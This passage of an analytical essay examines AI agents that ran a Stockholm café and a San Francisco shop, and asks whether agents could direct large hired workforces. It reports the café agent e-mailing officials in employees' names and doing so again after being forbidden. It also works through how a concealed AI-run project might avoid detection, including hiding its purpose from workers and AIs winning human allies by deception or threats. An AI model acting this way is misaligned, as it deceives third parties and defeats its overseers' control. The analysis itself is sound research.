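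The baristas stopped these mistakes before they reached the customers. They could see there was no stove and knew what wet bread is like. They couldn't undo the purchases, though, because the money was spent and the tomatoes were in the storeroom.

By early May, the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, but less than $5,000 of its budget remained, according to PBS's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish*. It had used up over $16,000 of the budget in its first few weeks. Much of this went on one-off setup costs, so it was too early to tell whether an established café could support itself. Sales over those roughly three weeks averaged about $270 a day, which is respectable for a new café in a side street, though it had just received free publicity from reporters from several countries.

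### Fewer than ten purchases a day

The effect of the advertising wore off. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost as much as the café's revenue or more. The 6,000 napkins would last 300 days at ten purchases a day and two napkins per purchase.

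Token costs are a particular problem for a quiet business because they can continue when nobody comes in. A human manager must also be paid at those times, but a small café can do without one by having its barista order the milk between customers. Mona worked in cycles of about 30 minutes, according to Business Today. If it kept to that schedule day and night, it would run 48 times a day, or nearly five times per purchase on a day with ten purchases. It would be cheaper to run Mona only when the stock changed or somebody wrote to it.

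The menu had shrunk too. By November, Mona ran on a newer model from OpenAI. Rubel Ali, one of the two baristas, said Mona had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food in the summer, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the visit. Unsold pastries had been going in the bin. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball, which keeps at room temperature. Families and office workers came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left.

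Mona had reduced the waste, which was easy for it to measure. It had no comparable record of customers who left without buying anything. Ali saw them, so he knew more about the café's main problem than its manager did. Customers could complain to Mona by a wall telephone, but Mona kept answering with the opening hours. The failure was nearly the opposite of the surplus orders in spring, and a newer model and a longer sales record didn't prevent it.

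### E-mails in other people's names

Most of these mistakes lay within the authority that Andon Labs had given its agents, as when Mona ordered the wrong food. But Mona overstepped that authority in its dealings with the alcohol licensing office. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona e-mailed the office in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. After Andon Labs told it to stop, Mona did it again in another employee's name.

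The second round of e-mails was unsanctioned, since Andon Labs had forbidden it. The first probably was too, because an instruction to run a café does not reasonably include permission to impersonate its staff. The e-mails had a physical purpose, which was to let the café serve alcohol. They could also have harmed somebody outside the experiment, because officials who find a false statement in an application will turn to the employee whose name is at the bottom.

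None of the shops has come closer than this to an unsanctioned physical event. In the other cases, an agent made a poor decision about something it was allowed to decide, or outsiders talked it into one. Four small businesses and a picnic are too few cases to show that such events are rare. The people in charge were also watching closely, so an agent had less opportunity to cause one and was more likely to be caught if it tried.

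Mona impersonated people again after being told to stop, perhaps for the same reason that it forgot its earlier orders. An e-mail system that only let it send messages under its own name would have been a better safeguard than instructions, as would a rule that a person must approve anything addressed to an authority.

### What a sponsored trial can show

Sceptics doubt that agents ran these businesses. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued that an AI isn't managing a café if a person asks it to write a job advertisement, posts the advertisement, collects the applications and then asks the AI which of 40 people to hire. The commenter is right about that, and to settle the matter Andon Labs would have to publish a record of each message, purchase and approval, including the cases where its staff stepped in without Mona asking.

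When an agent completes a step in a trial, that shows the step is possible under those conditions. Contractors painted a shop on Luna's instructions, for example, so an agent with a company card can get a shop painted. The trials don't show how often this would work, because each business ran only once and didn't use the same model throughout. If Luna had failed to find a painter, Andon Labs could also have waited, changed Luna's tools or found a painter itself.

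Andon Labs' motives also affect what we hear. It sells its expertise in testing agents, so it benefits from attention, and a story about 120 eggs attracts more attention than one about a correct delivery of milk. The published stories may therefore exaggerate how odd the agents' behaviour usually was. But a company that builds software for running businesses also has reason to overstate how autonomous the setup was. The strongest evidence is the evidence that doesn't depend on the company, such as the clerk's and barista's accounts and the SFGate reporter's observation that the shop was nearly empty.

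Luna and Mona failed to make a profit, but it's unclear how much of that was due to their management. New shops and cafés often lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs didn't open a similar shop with a human in charge for comparison. The founders didn't expect Luna's shop to be lucrative. A fair test would give a person the same premises, budget and staff, or at least compare the takings with those of nearby shops.

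Despite the losses, the walls in Cow Hollow were painted and the tomatoes in Stockholm arrived. A principal who wants one particular thing done may not mind overpaying for it. Profit matters for an agent that is meant to keep operating on its own, because a business that loses money lasts only as long as somebody keeps funding it.

Other people will soon be able to repeat these experiments. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced a research preview, with a waiting list, of Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses. Pion gives agents access to e-mail, telephone, banking and a browser. Andon Labs wants to see many more experiments than it could run itself, and some of them will presumably take place in firms that need the money and have no engineer on hand.

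## Can action through hired people grow beyond small errands?

Luna's shop had two full-time workers, and the café in Stockholm had two baristas. For a much larger project, an agent would have to direct dozens or hundreds of people. How hard that is depends a good deal on whether the agent can be honest with them.

In open growth, the workers and the authorities know who the employer is and roughly what the work is for. For example, a company might give its agent a bigger budget and more staff. In concealed growth, someone hides the employer or the purpose, usually because the work is illegal or because people would object to it. The difficulties of open growth are mostly money and management. Concealed growth has the same difficulties, and each extra worker is another person who may notice that something is wrong.

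### Software that already directs millions

Ride-hailing and delivery companies show that software can direct very large workforces. In early 2024, Uber had about 7 million drivers and couriers a month and roughly 30,000 employees, or more than 200 drivers and couriers for each employee. When a passenger requests a trip, the software picks a driver, sets the fare, suggests a route and takes the payment. Afterwards the passenger can rate the driver, and a driver with a low average can lose access to the app. This practice, known as algorithmic management, is older than today's language models.

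The company behind a ride-hailing app does a lot of work that passengers rarely see. Its lawyers write one standard contract for every driver in a country, so nobody has to negotiate with each driver separately. Other staff arrange checks on licences and criminal records, and buy insurance that pays if a driver hits a cyclist. Support staff help a driver whose passenger has collapsed, and decide who is right when a passenger says the car never came. The company also deals with city regulators and defends itself in court.

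An agent could answer many of the support messages and draft the contracts, but a legal person would still have to sign them. If the owners of an existing delivery company put an agent in charge, it would have all of this from the first day. An agent with only a payment card would have to rely on a marketplace, which may hold the money and settle disputes but doesn't plan the customer's project.

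Ride-hailing is also easier for software to manage than most large projects because it divides neatly into separate trips. The trips are much alike, most take less than an hour, and a late driver in one city doesn't delay a passenger in another. The driver's phone shows whether the car reached the address.

### The price of 100 photographs

Suppose a federation of village halls wants to know which halls a wheelchair user can enter. It asks its agent for a photograph of the entrance to each of 100 halls. The agent offers $25 per photograph, the median advertised pay per worker in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. Suppose also that 70% of the results are usable, and that the rest are too dark, show the wrong building or never arrive. If the agent pays for every hire, it needs on average

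100 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 143 hires,

which cost about $3,571, or $3,575 if we count whole hires. The 70% is an invented figure. A budget for 143 hires would also be enough only slightly more than half the time, because some batches turn out worse than average. To have a 95% chance of getting all 100 photographs, the federation should budget for about 156 hires, or $3,900.

A federation could probably afford that, but longer work costs far more. Paying the same 143 people $25 an hour for a 160-hour month would cost $572,000. An agent would need a rich principal or a good income to keep paying such sums, and neither Luna's shop nor the Stockholm café has made a profit. Agents could afford more of this work if they could reliably earn money online, for example by selling software.

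Finding people may be harder than paying them. Customers had filled at most 3% of the places on RentAHuman in February 2026, although many workers applied. An agent that chose applicants promptly and paid them reliably would probably do better, and it could rehire its good workers. If rehiring raised the share of usable photographs to 90%, the agent would need only about 111 hires. A customer who keeps changing names to stay hidden can't easily build up a group of regular workers, because they have no reason to trust each new name.

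The agent also has to tell good results from bad ones. Of the 143 results, about 43 are unusable. If the agent wrongly accepts one in five of those, around nine halls will have a wrong or useless photograph in the federation's files. It could pay a second person to check each hall, but that would double the bill. Photographs with a reliable record of time and place would help the agent spot pictures of the wrong building, but somebody would still have to measure a ramp to find out whether it is too steep.

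### Jobs that depend on each other

If one photographer fails, the other 99 photographs are still good. Now suppose the federation wants to build a ramp at one of the halls. Somebody has to measure the doorway before anyone can draw the ramp, and the builder needs the drawing, the materials and permission from the council. If the project has ten such tasks, each succeeds 70% of the time and a single failure ruins the whole, it succeeds with probability

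0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03.

Hiring several people for the same task helps if the agent can tell which result is good. If three people attempt each task independently, all three fail only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, and the ten-task project succeeds 76% of the time. That takes 30 hires instead of ten, and it works only for tasks that several people can each do separately, such as measuring a doorway, and not for tasks like building a ramp in front of it.

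Ordinary firms deal with this partly by telling people what the job is for. A builder who knows a ramp is for wheelchair users will notice that the door opens outwards and leaves them no room to turn, and he can phone the person who drew the plans.

Splitting a project into small pieces can hide its purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares this to a heist film in which the planner tells each team member only what they need to know. But workers who don't know the purpose can't correct the plan. For example, a builder who thinks he is making a loading platform has no reason to worry about the slope. If the workers also don't know about each other, they have to take every question to the agent, which has never seen the site.

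The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of workers. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 143 people form more than 10,000. Most of these pairs will never affect each other's work, but the agent has to know which ones will. An agent can answer messages day and night, and a better memory would avoid mistakes like the café's repeated orders, but a human site manager would help more. An agent that is expanding openly can hire one in the ordinary way, but a manager hired for a concealed operation would soon know enough to refuse or to call the police.

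### What workers notice

If one worker refuses a job, the agent can ask another. A refusal matters more if the job needs a rare skill or a licence, or if nearly everyone who hears about it refuses. Refusals matter less as machines take over more of the work. According to Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies*, AI mainly changes how quickly a wish is granted and "how few people have to agree" first. A dishonest businessman might once have needed a bookkeeper and a secretary, either of whom could have quit. If an agent does the office work, perhaps only the people who do the physical work can still refuse.

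Workers can also report a job to the platform or the police. Suppose that each worker on a concealed project has a 1% chance of reporting something odd, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports anything is then

0.99¹⁴³ ≈ 0.24

for 143 workers, and

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

for 500. A report becomes more likely than not at about 70 workers. On these invented numbers, a concealed project could easily use ten people but would be very unlikely to get through 500 hires unreported.

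A report achieves little unless somebody acts on it. If the platform or the police look into only one report in ten, each worker has a 0.1% chance of causing an investigation, and there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 workers does. Having more staff to read the reports could therefore strengthen this limit, as could making reports easier for workers to send.

Independence is again the weakest assumption. Suppose that half of all concealed projects look completely innocent to workers, so nobody reports them, while each worker on the other half has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the chance that 500 workers produce no report is about 50% instead of 0.7%, because adding workers never produces a report on the innocent-looking half.

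Links between workers' reports can also make discovery more likely. One worker may describe a strange job on a forum, and others may recognise it. If the police examine one account, they may find payments to all the other workers.

### Parcels and sabotage

People have run concealed projects through strangers for years. In parcel-reshipping fraud, criminals buy goods with stolen card details and send them to people who answered advertisements for work at home. The recruits forward the goods, often to another country, and many of them believe they have an ordinary job in logistics. *Drops for Stuff*, a 2015 study by Shuang Hao and colleagues, found that one operation had shipped nearly 6,000 packages in nine months. It estimated that all such schemes together bring in about $1.8 billion a year.

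These frauds are discovered when a cardholder disputes a charge, a shop traces a delivery, or a recruit complains that her wages never arrived. The recruit is usually traced first, because her address was on the parcel. The organisers may be abroad and can replace her. A report can therefore end one person's part without ending the scheme, so the 0.7% above is a poor guide to whether a project would fail. Reshipping has also grown large for much the same reason as ride-hailing, since each parcel is a separate small job and nobody has to coordinate the recruits.

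Sabotage by recruits in Europe involved harder tasks and fewer people. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, counts 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, including arson, vandalism and damage to railways. It identifies 172 people who took part, about 95% of whom had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was their most important motive. About half did not live in the country they targeted, and most of those travellers received only a few hundred euros. Eleven of the 172 were under 18.

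Some recruits did not know they were working for Moscow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026). But ICCT found that roughly nine in ten had acted with at least one other person, so a lone stranger who does one job and disappears is the exception.

Many of the incidents became public long after they happened. ICCT had added 41 incidents since its previous report, and 29 of them were older cases it had missed. ICCT says many cases come out only when an investigation ends or new evidence points to Russia. It doesn't count how many began with a recruit who went to the police, so we can't use these cases to judge whether the 1% above is realistic.

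They do show that one discovery can lead to others. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that prosecutors charged at least 20 people in Lithuania and Poland after one plot involving parcel devices. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* describes how European intelligence services gradually mapped a wider network after a case involving a group of British recruits.

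The attacks' success rate is hard to estimate. The German broadcaster DW reported an earlier count of 110 acts up to July 2025, of which 89 were carried out and 21 were foiled. Novinite reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. Both can be true, because the services don't publish every plot they stop. Undetected cases are also missing. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and investigators there rarely identify who was responsible.

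Poland's internal security agency says that in 2023 Russia relied mainly on one-time recruits it found online, but in 2024 and 2025 it put more effort into organised cells, drew on criminal groups and preferred people with police or military experience. We would expect this change if strangers hired by message are good enough for vandalism but unreliable for anything more complicated. Russia may also be responding to arrests, since the agency counts 62 in its recent espionage cases.

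In both precedents, people planned the work and recruited the workers. An agent could take over much of the messaging and might do it more cheaply. The sabotage campaign also had a government's money and territory where its organisers could work safely, yet investigators have identified only 172 participants in four years. The true number is surely higher, but probably far below the workforce of even a small delivery company.

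### Allies instead of errands

In a 2022 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs could act through human allies without relying on hundreds of strangers. He assumes that AI systems with roughly human abilities are working together against humanity. He estimates that the developer of the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year on the computing power used to train it. These copies could win allies by deceiving people, threatening them or promising them better treatment later. The allies would rent buildings and servers, which the authorities would find hard to spot because the property would officially belong to humans. A fairly modest amount of property could house a huge number of AIs.

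A plan with five allies avoids much of the arithmetic above. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, nobody does so 95% of the time. But someone who knows that she is hiding an AI from its owners has a much better reason to go to the police than someone photographing a doorway. If the chance is 20% for each ally, the plan stays secret only

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or 33% of the time. The limit on this plan is therefore how loyal the allies are.

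Some people knowingly help a hostile project. ICCT found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in 26 of its 172 cases, and all but one of those people knew whom they were working for. Some had approached Russian intelligence themselves. They were willing to carry out more ambitious attacks than the others, but they tended to cost more. However, they had a country and a cause to be loyal to, and it is unclear how many people would feel the same about an AI. An AI might have to rely more on money or threats.

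The allies Karnofsky describes also need a motive before they have seen any benefit, so much depends on how persuasive an AI can be. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in which humans and AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the experiments on political opinions, they rated their agreement with a British policy before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with the effect of a chat on a neutral topic.

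AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and response speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. It also made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. An agent recruiting by text could use the same advantage and hold many conversations at once. A telephone call would limit this advantage because the agent would have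 to speak at a pace people could follow.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with a neutral chat, while Claude increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

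Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Getting an ally to keep a secret for a year would therefore take more than one good conversation. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the study didn't test this. A monthly wage also gives a worker a recurring reason to stay, even if the AI isn't persuasive.

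### Institutions as a limit

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already objected to tests in which participants gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily and lose little by it. The objection applies more strongly to a £1 bonus. The new results therefore don't refute the prediction, but they make it look less safe, because Narayanan and Kapoor based it on the idea that human performance is already close to the limit, and trained humans clearly did worse than AI here. In a better test, people would be asked to give up something they would miss, though researchers can't ethically ask them to risk prison.

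Their broader argument, that a system has to earn the right to make consequential decisions, would hold even if the prediction failed. They expect a system that ignored the law in a simple job to face "immediate shutdown and redesign". The café in Stockholm is a small counterexample, because its agent impersonated employees twice and was still running the café in November, though by then on a different model. The company wanted publicity and so had reason to be patient, while an ordinary employer might have switched the agent off. But misbehaving agents will be removed only if the people in charge would rather lose them than put up with their behaviour. Competition could make employers more tolerant if rivals save enough money with agents that make similar mistakes.

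Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies best to an agent that expands openly. A bank, an insurer or an employment inspector can stop the agent's company from hiring its next hundred workers, however clever the agent is. They have much less influence over someone who pays five people in cash without asking permission. The limits there are mostly those the saboteurs faced, such as incompetent recruits and one arrest leading police to another.

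Institutions also give power to the agents they accept. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together, rather than from skill at scheming. An agent that phones a caretaker on behalf of the federation of village halls doesn't need 37 claims to get the door unlocked, because the caretaker knows the federation, and the federation can confirm that the agent is allowed to ask.
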